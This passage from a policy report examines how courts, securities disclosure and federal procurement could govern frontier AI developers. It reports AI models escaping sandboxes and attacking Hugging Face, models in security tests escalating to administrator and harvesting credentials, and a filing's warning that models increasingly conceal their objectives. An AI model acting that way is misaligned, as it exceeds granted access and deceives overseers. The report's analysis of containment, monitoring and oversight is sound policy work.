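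Judges are more willing to issue narrow orders. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks because his former girlfriend said he would use it to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order protected an identifiable person and only continued a suspension OpenAI had already imposed. A month earlier, a Vermont judge had refused an emergency request to stop OpenAI from altering its model (Vermont Superior Court, *Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026).

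A court asked to halt all new models could instead forbid OpenAI from testing the hacking abilities of models without safeguards until an outside expert has checked the sandbox. The evidence for such an order is the Hugging Face attack, so the judge wouldn't need to take a view on the risk of human extinction. Better containment would also reduce the risk of a much worse escape, so a plaintiff who cares mainly about catastrophe may do better by suing over the break-ins that have already happened.

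### The case against letting judges do this

In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a suit in which several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions under nuisance law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges are worse placed than an agency to set such caps because they lack its scientific, economic and technological resources. They can't commission their own research or consult the public, and they see only the evidence that the parties present. The same limits apply to cases about frontier models, which change faster than power plants.

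But the power companies won because Congress had given the job to the Environmental Protection Agency. No federal agency has a comparable job for frontier models, so if judges don't decide, perhaps nobody will. Judges also get help from experts. The Wilsonville trial lasted 104 days and included a good deal of expert testimony on chemistry and geology. After weeks of testimony from people who build sandboxes, a judge could probably decide whether OpenAI's was carelessly designed. But an elected legislature has a much better claim than a judge to decide whether humanity should build smarter models at all.

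Another objection to Florida's suit is that one county judge would be governing a national industry. OpenAI can't build a separate model for Florida, so a ban on new models would affect people in every state. Two judges could also issue incompatible orders. The Constitution limits how far a state can control business elsewhere, although in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. By that logic, Florida could more easily restrict which models OpenAI sells to Floridians than which ones it trains. California is in a better position because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. A state can generally regulate dangerous activity on its own territory, including at a chemical plant that ships its products nationwide.

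OpenAI can also object that no legislature has told it how secure a sandbox must be. Congress hasn't passed the bills that would require audits, and it seems unfair to punish a company for missing a standard that didn't exist when it acted. The privacy group EPIC replies in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." Courts have long applied general duties to new machines before legislatures wrote specific ones. California also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, and the company can hardly say it had no notice of those. The objection has more force against penalties than against an injunction, because an injunction tells the company what to do from now on, and a court can punish the company only if it then disobeys.

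Finally, developers may say that an order against building a model restricts speech. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as expression, and American courts are especially reluctant to allow orders that stop speech before it happens. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a website that distributed a program for copying DVDs. The court held that the code was speech, but that the government had more freedom to regulate what the program did than what it communicated. Breaking into a server is something a program does, so an order about sandboxes would probably survive. Uthmeier's demand that ChatGPT stop talking in the first person is much more vulnerable because it targets the words themselves.

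### How a court could check compliance

A court cannot enforce an injunction against careless testing if nobody outside the company can see the tests. Judges have dealt with this problem before by appointing a monitor, an outsider who inspects the company and reports to the judge. Usually the two sides propose candidates, the judge chooses one, and the company pays the monitor. The order gives the monitor access to staff and records. If the monitor finds a violation, the plaintiff can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt, which can mean daily fines until it complies.

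The closest precedent for court control of AI development is probably Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement. It created a committee of three software experts with offices at Microsoft and access to its source code. The committee investigated complaints from competitors and helped check that Microsoft was giving them usable technical documents. Some of that work took years longer than planned, and court supervision lasted until 2011.

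A similar order against OpenAI would have to be specific, as an FTC order does. It might require the company to:

- have an outside team try to find a way out of the sandbox before each dangerous test,
- keep people on duty who can stop the test at any hour,
- preserve records that the agents themselves can't alter, and
- tell victims and the attorney general about an escape within a fixed time.

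The monitor could also run drills. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from the victim, so an obvious drill is to stage a harmless escape without warning and time how long the staff take to notice. A judge could understand the resulting number and compare it with the next year's.

The order's wording would also affect how soon it applies. In California, an appeal generally suspends an injunction that requires a company to take new steps, but not one that only forbids something. Bonta would therefore do better to ask for a ban on testing without these precautions than for an order to adopt them.

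Companies sometimes resist court-appointed monitors. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, she appointed a former Justice Department official as its monitor. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and accused him of investigating its business too broadly, but an appeals court let him stay. An AI developer would have more reason to worry, since a monitor could do serious damage by copying a model's weights or describing an unpatched vulnerability in a public filing. To reduce these risks, the judge could seal the reports and require the monitor to work on the company's machines.

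Finding the right person would be harder. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to join one. California's new framework for certifying independent evaluators may eventually enlarge the pool of candidates.

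## What securities law makes developers disclose

A judge can usually send a monitor into a laboratory only after the developer has lost or settled a case, but a developer must describe its risks before it sells shares to the public. These include risks from models that nobody outside the company has used. The Securities Act of 1933 requires the developer to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Most American companies use Form S-1.

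The S-1 covers the company's business, accounts, management, important legal proceedings and main investment risks. The company must also add anything else needed to keep those statements from being misleading. SEC staff review the S-1 and send questions, and the company can't complete any sales until it takes effect. But the staff don't vouch for its accuracy, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

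### What counts as material

A company has to disclose a risk only if it is material, which in securities law means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Learned Hand's formula for negligence also uses probability and magnitude, but here magnitude means the effect on the company and its investors.

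Anthropic raised money privately at a valuation of $965 billion before its offering. Suppose there was a 2% chance of an accident that led governments to shut down its models and halved that value. The expected loss would be about $9.7 billion, and any sensible investor would want to know about the risk.

Human extinction fits the materiality test badly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By the test's formula, hardly anything could be more material, but selling the shares wouldn't protect an investor from extinction. According to The State of AI, a website, securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, and lawyers could call extinction either the most material risk ever filed or a category error. Smaller disasters are easier to handle, because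 shareholders would survive an accident that kills 50 people and could sue.

Whether a risk is material also depends on the size of the company. A runaway agent that would be material to Anthropic may not be material to Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. A conglomerate may therefore have to disclose less than a standalone developer about an equally dangerous model.

### Who pays for a misleading filing

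Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought registered shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact it needed to include. The company is liable even if it neither meant to deceive buyers nor was careless. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the offering are also liable unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

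This gives bankers a reason to ask about safety before anything goes wrong. But few of them can judge whether a sandbox is secure, and a company's financial auditors don't examine its models.

A buyer's damages are roughly the price paid minus the value of the shares at the time of the suit. Someone who paid $83 for a share now worth $50 could claim $33, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Nobody can recover more than the offering price. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, so buyers in the offering could recover at most about $81.3 billion, 16 times what Facebook agreed to pay the FTC in 2019. The damages would go to investors, not to people injured by a model.

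### Forecasts in a first offering

Many statements about AI safety are predictions, and in 1995 Congress gave listed companies a safe harbor against private suits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. It applies if the company attached meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, when buyers know least about the company and it has the most to gain from exaggerating.

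A developer that predicts in its S-1 that its safeguards will keep up with its models therefore can't rely on the safe harbor, but it still has some defences. Courts have long held that specific warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading, and a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it is mistaken. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer could therefore mislead investors by saying it believed its monitoring was adequate without disclosing that it hadn't tested the monitoring, or that its own safety team had concluded the opposite. It wouldn't have to disclose every junior employee's doubts.

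The safe harbor becomes available for later forecasts once the company is listed, so the law is strictest at the start.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that does this must publish its S-1 and earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow in which it pitches its shares. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and launched its roadshow 15 days later, on November 10 (Anthropic, 2026). It amended the filing between those dates, and the amendments matter because Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on November 18.

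*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The passages on Anthropic's internal use of its models are more informative than the warning about existential risk, which got most of the attention. Anthropic wrote that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including its safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems and the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

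Mills reports that Anthropic also described actual incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, but investors have to rely on its word for that.

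The S-1 also has to cover material disputes with the government. Anthropic told investors about its court fight with the Pentagon and about the FTC's investigation. Agencies often keep investigations secret, so this duty can reveal one the public doesn't know about, though the FTC had already confirmed its investigation.

### The threshold amendment

Anthropic's most important disclosure concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The company would meet the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, if it had a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it came to "observe or expect" AI helping to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the earlier rate. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and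 the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

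A day earlier, Anthropic had written in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had seen some of the private evidence. It calculated that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

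Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said it would publish more on the subject soon, so it probably wasn't trying to hide the news. But investors heard first, and Section 11 gave the company a strong reason to tell them. If it had left the November 2 wording in place, it would have been selling shares with an outdated statement about a risk it had called significant.

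This is probably the best example so far of a danger inside a laboratory coming to light through securities law, but Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

### OpenAI's delayed offering

OpenAI expected news of its confidential filing to leak, so it announced on June 8 that it had submitted a draft registration statement of its own, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It does not appear to have published a registration statement since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors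 were less interested than it had hoped.

The delay matters for safety because OpenAI would probably have to describe the Hugging Face attack, any other important escapes and the state lawsuits in its S-1. California's attorney general, for example, who complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, could compare those descriptions with what the company had told his office.

### The SEC's cases against false claims about AI

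The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with most orders. That April, the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand.

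These cases showed that the SEC would apply its ordinary fraud rules to claims about AI, including claims by private companies raising money. They did little to clarify what a developer may say about safety. Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled, so no court ruled on their claims, and the SEC could show that claims were false by counting the people doing the work. None of the four cases involved a developer that had understated how dangerous its model was.

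The SEC's case against Boeing is a better precedent. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Boeing paid $200 million to settle in 2022, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC could compare the public assurance with an internal review, so it didn't have to define a safe aircraft. It could make the same comparison if a developer told investors that its experimental models were under control after its engineers had reported that they weren't.

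The SEC had less success with SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims over the company's risk disclosures, but let the SEC pursue a claim that a security statement on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

### Are risk factors just boilerplate?

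Lawyers have an incentive to list every possible danger, because a company is rarely sued for warning too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. He complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and he thinks the company played down the danger to sound normal. A reader could therefore finish 94 pages of warnings and still underestimate existential risk, the most important of them.

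But a vague warning can be misleading. Facebook told investors in its annual report for 2016 that someone could misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has happened as a mere possibility. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. The appeals court's ruling encourages corrections like Anthropic's November 2 amendment, which replaced a warning that the company might fail to notice an acceleration with an admission that it had failed to notice one.

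Changes in wording are often the most informative part of a filing. The economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared companies' reports over time and found that companies that changed their language tended to have lower returns afterwards, especially when the changes were in the risk factors. Investors mostly failed to notice these changes. Readers looking for information about frontier risks therefore have reason to compare each filing with the previous one.

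False statements about internal models are harder to catch because outsiders can't see the models. But an employee who knows that a filing is false, such as a safety researcher, can report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The law also protects whistleblowers from retaliation.

### A disclosed danger can continue

Securities law prohibits Anthropic from misleading investors about its models but doesn't stop it from building them, so the company could accurately warn that it may lose control of its research and then carry on. Meeting the threshold in Anthropic's own policy triggers plans such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, both human and AI. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to those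 unilaterally.

Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to demand more caution. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This structure may protect Anthropic's safety work from shareholders who want faster growth, and Mills thinks that pressure for growth could increasingly conflict with the company's safety commitments. The structure equally protects management from shareholders who read the risk factors and want the company to slow down. Those shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money but wouldn't stop a training run.

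Even an active shareholder may not care about dangers that fall mainly on the public. An accident that hurt a million people but cost the company little would affect the public far more than the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This would give the public that information, but someone would still need the power to act on it.

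Private developers have to disclose much less than public ones. They may not defraud their investors, but they can negotiate with a few wealthy funds and keep the documents secret. Companies used to need the stock market to raise very large sums, but Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round before it went public. A developer that doesn't want to publish its risks can therefore delay going public.

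## Safety terms in government purchasing contracts

Companies choose whether to sell to the government, just as they choose whether to list on the stock market. But beyond disclosure, a government buyer can require a vendor to test its model, report changes and accept inspections, and can stop paying if the vendor refuses. In September 2026 the federal government finished a standard contract clause for AI that mostly protects the government's data and limits political bias. The clause does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

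### From a White House memo to a developer's duty

The process starts with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. OMB's memos bind agencies, not companies. Three of them shape how agencies buy AI:

- M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. An agency must test "high-impact" AI before relying on it, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits.
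- M-25-22, from the same day, covers purchasing. It tells agencies to put terms in their contracts on data ownership, monitoring and the use of government data for training, and to prefer American products.
- M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies must require the large language models (LLMs) they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

The General Services Administration (GSA) turns these policies into contract text for much of the government, because it negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. The best known of these contracts is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of approved vendors and prices. GSA can change its purchasing rules quickly by issuing a "deviation" from them. According to a July memo from GSA (2026), deviations may add language that an executive order or OMB memo requires, and GSA's buyers must follow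 the deviations.

A vendor takes on the duty when it signs a contract containing the clause. If it already has a Schedule contract, GSA sends it a "mass modification" and gives it 60 days to accept. The vendor has little room to negotiate. A note from the law firm Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, says that GSA's contracting officers often refuse to grant exceptions and that GSA may decline to extend the contract of a vendor that hasn't accepted. GSA once threatened to cut off new orders to vendors that had not accepted its vaccine mandate.

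The vendor must then pass some of the terms on to its suppliers through flow-down clauses. The government can check compliance by requesting documents or running its own tests. If it finds a breach, it can suspend use of the model or terminate the contract, and in some cases charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

Lying about compliance can cost far more. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while hiding an important breach can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The law firm Baker Botts notes that OMB's December memo calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", wording that seems designed to make this law apply. An employee who knows about the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases across all industries in fiscal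 year 2025.

If a vendor hid that it had removed the safeguards its contract required and billed $2 million for the model, and a court found the model worthless to the agency, the damages could reach $6 million before penalties. But under a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, OMB can't make a breach material just by calling it that. In 2018, a federal court found a breach immaterial because the government had kept buying after learning of it.

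### The March and June drafts

GSA published the first draft of its AI contract clause on March 6, 2026, the same week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. Contractors objected, and GSA published a much milder version on June 17. The table compares the text of the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the June version. For the June version, it relies on descriptions by two law firms, in Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

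| Term | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor sells to the government or uses in its work on the contract | Only LLMs that process government data, with exemptions for common products such as word processors and for incidental uses |
| Permitted government uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and work described in the contract or order |
| Refusals by the model | None based on the vendor's "discretionary policies" | Ban on refusals removed |
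| American-made systems | American systems only, with no foreign components | Contractors must "maximize" their use of US-controlled LLMs; incidental foreign components allowed if they create no security or foreign-control risk |
| "Unbiased AI" principles | Vendor must make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Vendor must ensure compliance |
| Trade secrets | No express exemption from disclosure | Vendor can withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets |
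| Notice and cure | No warning required before termination | Written warning and a chance to fix the problem before the vendor owes removal costs |
| Liability | Reasonable removal costs after termination over bias, with no cap | The same costs, with a cap set by the contracting officer |

The most important change for safety was the removal of the ban on refusals. The March draft would not have required vendors to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. But according to Baker Botts, the ban would have covered safeguards around the model, such as its standing instructions, content filters and restrictions on use. If a developer trained its model to refuse questions about growing pathogens and also ran a separate filter to catch requests that got through, an agency could have objected to the filter.

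The government had a reasonable argument for some version of this term. A biodefense laboratory needs answers that a developer shouldn't give to the public, and it would be strange if a company could veto an elected government's lawful research. However, the draft covered every agency that bought through GSA, whatever its work, and didn't require a substitute when a safeguard was removed. It also required truthful answers, which Baker Botts saw as conflicting with the limits on refusals, because developers often make a model refuse questions it can't answer reliably.

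Baker Botts also warned that the March draft would prohibit safeguards that the EU's AI Act requires. This seems overstated, since a safeguard required by law is hardly a "discretionary" policy.

Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* notes that the government traditionally buys commercial software under the vendor's standard license, after removing any terms that break federal law. The March draft instead overrode the license. In June GSA dropped its claim to use a model for any lawful purpose but kept the rule that the clause prevails over conflicting agreements.

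The rule on American products also became more practical. Baker Botts describes a typical AI system as an American company's model, trained on data labeled in Kenya and running on chips from Taiwan. It is hard to say whether such a system contains foreign "components", and a strict reading of the March ban might have left the government with no AI systems to buy.

Only the neutrality requirement became stricter in the June draft. Vendors had to "ensure" compliance, so a slanted answer could put a vendor in breach even if it had tried hard to avoid one. GSA could test for bias with its own questions without showing them to the vendor in advance. This secrecy prevents developers from training their models to pass those questions, but it also makes a bad test harder for the vendor to challenge. The draft therefore required GSA to reveal its methods if it punished a vendor over the results.

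Both drafts had some terms that would help with a misbehaving agent. They required the vendor to give the government a way to oversee the system and trace its steps, and to report security incidents within 72 hours. The system also had to summarize the steps it took between a request and its answer. These summaries help reveal honest mistakes, but they are weak evidence about an agent that is trying to deceive its operator, because the agent may write them itself.

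### One model and four suppliers

The June draft divided an AI product's suppliers into four roles. Imagine that the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a tool that summarizes disability claims. Under the definitions in the draft, the suppliers might be:

1. an LLM Developer, the frontier laboratory that trains the model,
2. an LLM System Operator, the cloud company that hosts and runs it,
3. an LLM System Integrator, a consultancy that writes the tool's instructions, connects it to the department's manuals and sets its guardrails, and
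4. an LLM Service Provider, a software firm with 200 employees that sells the finished tool to the department.

Under the June draft, the software firm holding the GSA contract would have had to determine each supplier's role and pass on whichever of four shorter clauses matched it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements would have reached companies with no government contract of their own.

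Suppose the laboratory updates its model, and the new version invents medical facts more often. The June draft required the contractor to tell the government about a change that might make the model less truthful or less safe within seven days of identifying it. The laboratory will probably notice the problem first, during testing. But the software firm has to answer to GSA, and it may have bought access to the model by clicking "I agree" on terms it couldn't negotiate. If the laboratory refuses the flow-down clause, the firm can find another model, give up the federal contract, or promise something it can't check.

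Baker Botts described a similar firm when it criticized the March draft. Pullin and colleagues thought the June version had not fully solved the problem, partly because some suppliers might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

The problem is worse with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software firm may have no contract with the model's developer in which to include a flow-down clause. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for these developers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the June draft, with complaints that included the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

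### The clause GSA adopted

GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would issue the clause as a deviation or through formal rulemaking. GSA chose to start with a deviation. It released the final text at the end of September, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause therefore binds vendors whose contracts contain it, although GSA has not yet added it to its permanent regulations. GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update to Schedule contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's note *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

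The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which an LLM is an important feature. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. The contractor must:

- use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective,
- use its best efforts to vet the subcontractors it chooses,
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and
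- tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails, makes it more biased or degrades its performance.

The last duty is the closest the clause comes to regulating frontier safety. It would give the government useful information if a developer relaxed its safeguards to please customers. But the contractor can report a change after making it, and because the duty covers only changes, the contractor wouldn't have to report guardrails that were weak from the beginning.

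The government can suspend its use of a model at any time and can test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". This wording seems broad enough for GSA to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or bioweapons, so a later administration might be able to start such tests without rewriting the clause. An administration could equally use this power for political purposes. Most of the language on "unbiased AI" is gone, which relieved the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could apply that label to any content they wanted to exclude, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*.

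GSA also capped a vendor's liability for removal costs when the government terminates an order for cause. The cap is 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. At that price, the cap would be 25 cents, so the pressure to comply would have to come mainly from the threat of losing the government as a customer or facing a False Claims Act suit.

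The biggest change for developers was in the flow-down rules, where GSA dropped the four roles and now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. Nvidia had lobbied for this approach, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

In the veterans' example, the laboratory might license its model to the cloud company, which runs it on its own servers. The laboratory never handles a veteran's file, so it probably isn't a subcontractor and has no duties under the clause. If the software firm instead sends its requests to the laboratory's servers, the clause covers the laboratory, even though the model is equally capable in both cases.

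Nvidia's principle makes sense for privacy, because a company can't leak data it has never had. It works badly for frontier risks, because the laboratory decides what the model can do and knows its test results, while the cloud company may know little more than how much computing power the model needs.

### Purchasing terms closer to frontier risk

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 deals more directly with frontier models. It directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys and to build them into its purchasing rules. Baker Botts says the requirements will cover source code, model weights and training methods. Protecting the weights would help prevent criminal and terrorist misuse, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

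Section 1513 binds the Pentagon, but developers have to meet the new standards only once the Pentagon puts them in its contracts. The law firm Baker Botts still called the standards "forthcoming" in March 2026. They may also do little about loss of control, because a laboratory can guard its model weights well against foreign spies and still give its own AI agents far too much access to its computers.

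The government's main testing programme for dangerous capabilities is separate from purchasing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their release. In 2025, the center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

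But these agreements are voluntary. The center can't use them to make a company delay a release, and a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. GSA could change this fairly easily by refusing to buy any frontier model that the center hasn't tested. Testing before sale would then be mandatory for every developer that wanted to sell to the agencies GSA serves.

States can set their own purchasing terms. California requires vendors to disclose generative AI in the products they offer, and state agencies must assess its risks before buying it. These rules bind any vendor that wants the state's business, but they mainly address risks from the state's own use of the product. In March 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to propose certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The certifications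 don't bind vendors until the state adopts them, and none of these subjects is specific to frontier models.

### How much leverage the government has

The federal government is an enormous customer overall but a small one for frontier developers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A full $200 million spent in that one year would have been about 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which passed $20 billion, and about 0.05% of the roughly $400 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in. The $1 chatbot deals gave the government even less money to withhold.

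The government has somewhat more influence than these figures show. Developers may accept a small contract because they hope for larger ones, or because having a government customer reassures banks and hospitals. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why they sold a year of access for $1.

The government has much more leverage over intermediaries than over the AI developers themselves. Palantir, for example, wanted GSA to withdraw the AI clause entirely, but it got more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments. A company this dependent on public contracts will usually accept terms it dislikes, but it can't make a developer such as OpenAI retrain a model.

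The government's leverage also depends on what it asks for. Suppose a developer expects a $60 million profit on a $200 million contract. It would accept an outside test that cost $5 million, especially if it already ran similar tests. It would reject a rule that delayed its next model by a month for all its customers if it expected the delay to cost $500 million. Purchasing terms are therefore better suited to obtaining tests and information than to stopping a release.

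A government that asks for too much may also end up with worse products. Baker Botts warned that the March draft could drive away the leading developers and leave agencies with smaller, less capable vendors. Between March and September, GSA dropped or softened most of the terms that vendors disliked, apparently in response to such complaints. The public benefited from some of these changes, such as the end of the ban on refusals, but vendors could use the same bargaining power against a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities.

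### Why the clause doesn't require dangerous-capability tests

The simplest explanation for the lack of safety terms is that nobody told GSA to require them. In its memos, OMB asked for contract terms on data, American products and neutrality, and GSA wrote those terms. GSA narrowed its aims further in June, when it changed the clause's title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding the data within LLMs. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the result as requirements on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

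These priorities are also natural for a buyer. An agency suffers directly if a vendor leaks its files or trains models on its secrets, or if the vendor's model gives its staff false answers. If a terrorist uses the same model to make a pathogen, the agency is no worse off than anyone else, and refusing to buy the model would not have stopped him. A benefits office has no staff who could judge whether a model's advice on virology is dangerous.

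The law also limits the safety terms that federal buyers can add. Venable notes that federal rules generally require a waiver before a buyer adds terms inconsistent with normal commercial practice. The president's power over purchasing comes from a statute meant to make purchasing economical and efficient. Baker Botts says that three federal appeals courts have applied the "major questions" doctrine to presidential purchasing orders. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance. A court might decide that a clause requiring every frontier developer to test its models for bioweapons risks is industry regulation rather than a purchasing term.

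These objections are weakest for loss-of-control incidents. An agency that installs an AI agent on its own network has an obvious interest in whether the agent stays within its limits. Before signing, it could reasonably require that someone try to make the agent break out of those limits, and it could ask how quickly the vendor can shut the agent down. Such tests would protect the agency as a fire inspection protects a prospective tenant, and they would produce evidence useful to everyone else.

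Purchasing terms are much harder to justify for a model used only inside the laboratory, because the government isn't buying it. Contracts can still impose conditions on how a vendor runs its business. The Drug-Free Workplace Act of 1988, for example, makes many federal contractors ban illegal drugs in the workplaces where they do government work. A similar condition could require developers to contain their experimental agents, although Congress, not a purchasing agency, wrote the drug rule.

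## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

A government buyer can also press a developer to drop safety restrictions. In 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and in early 2026 the government tried to bar the company from all federal work. One court has ruled mostly for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

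### Two forbidden uses

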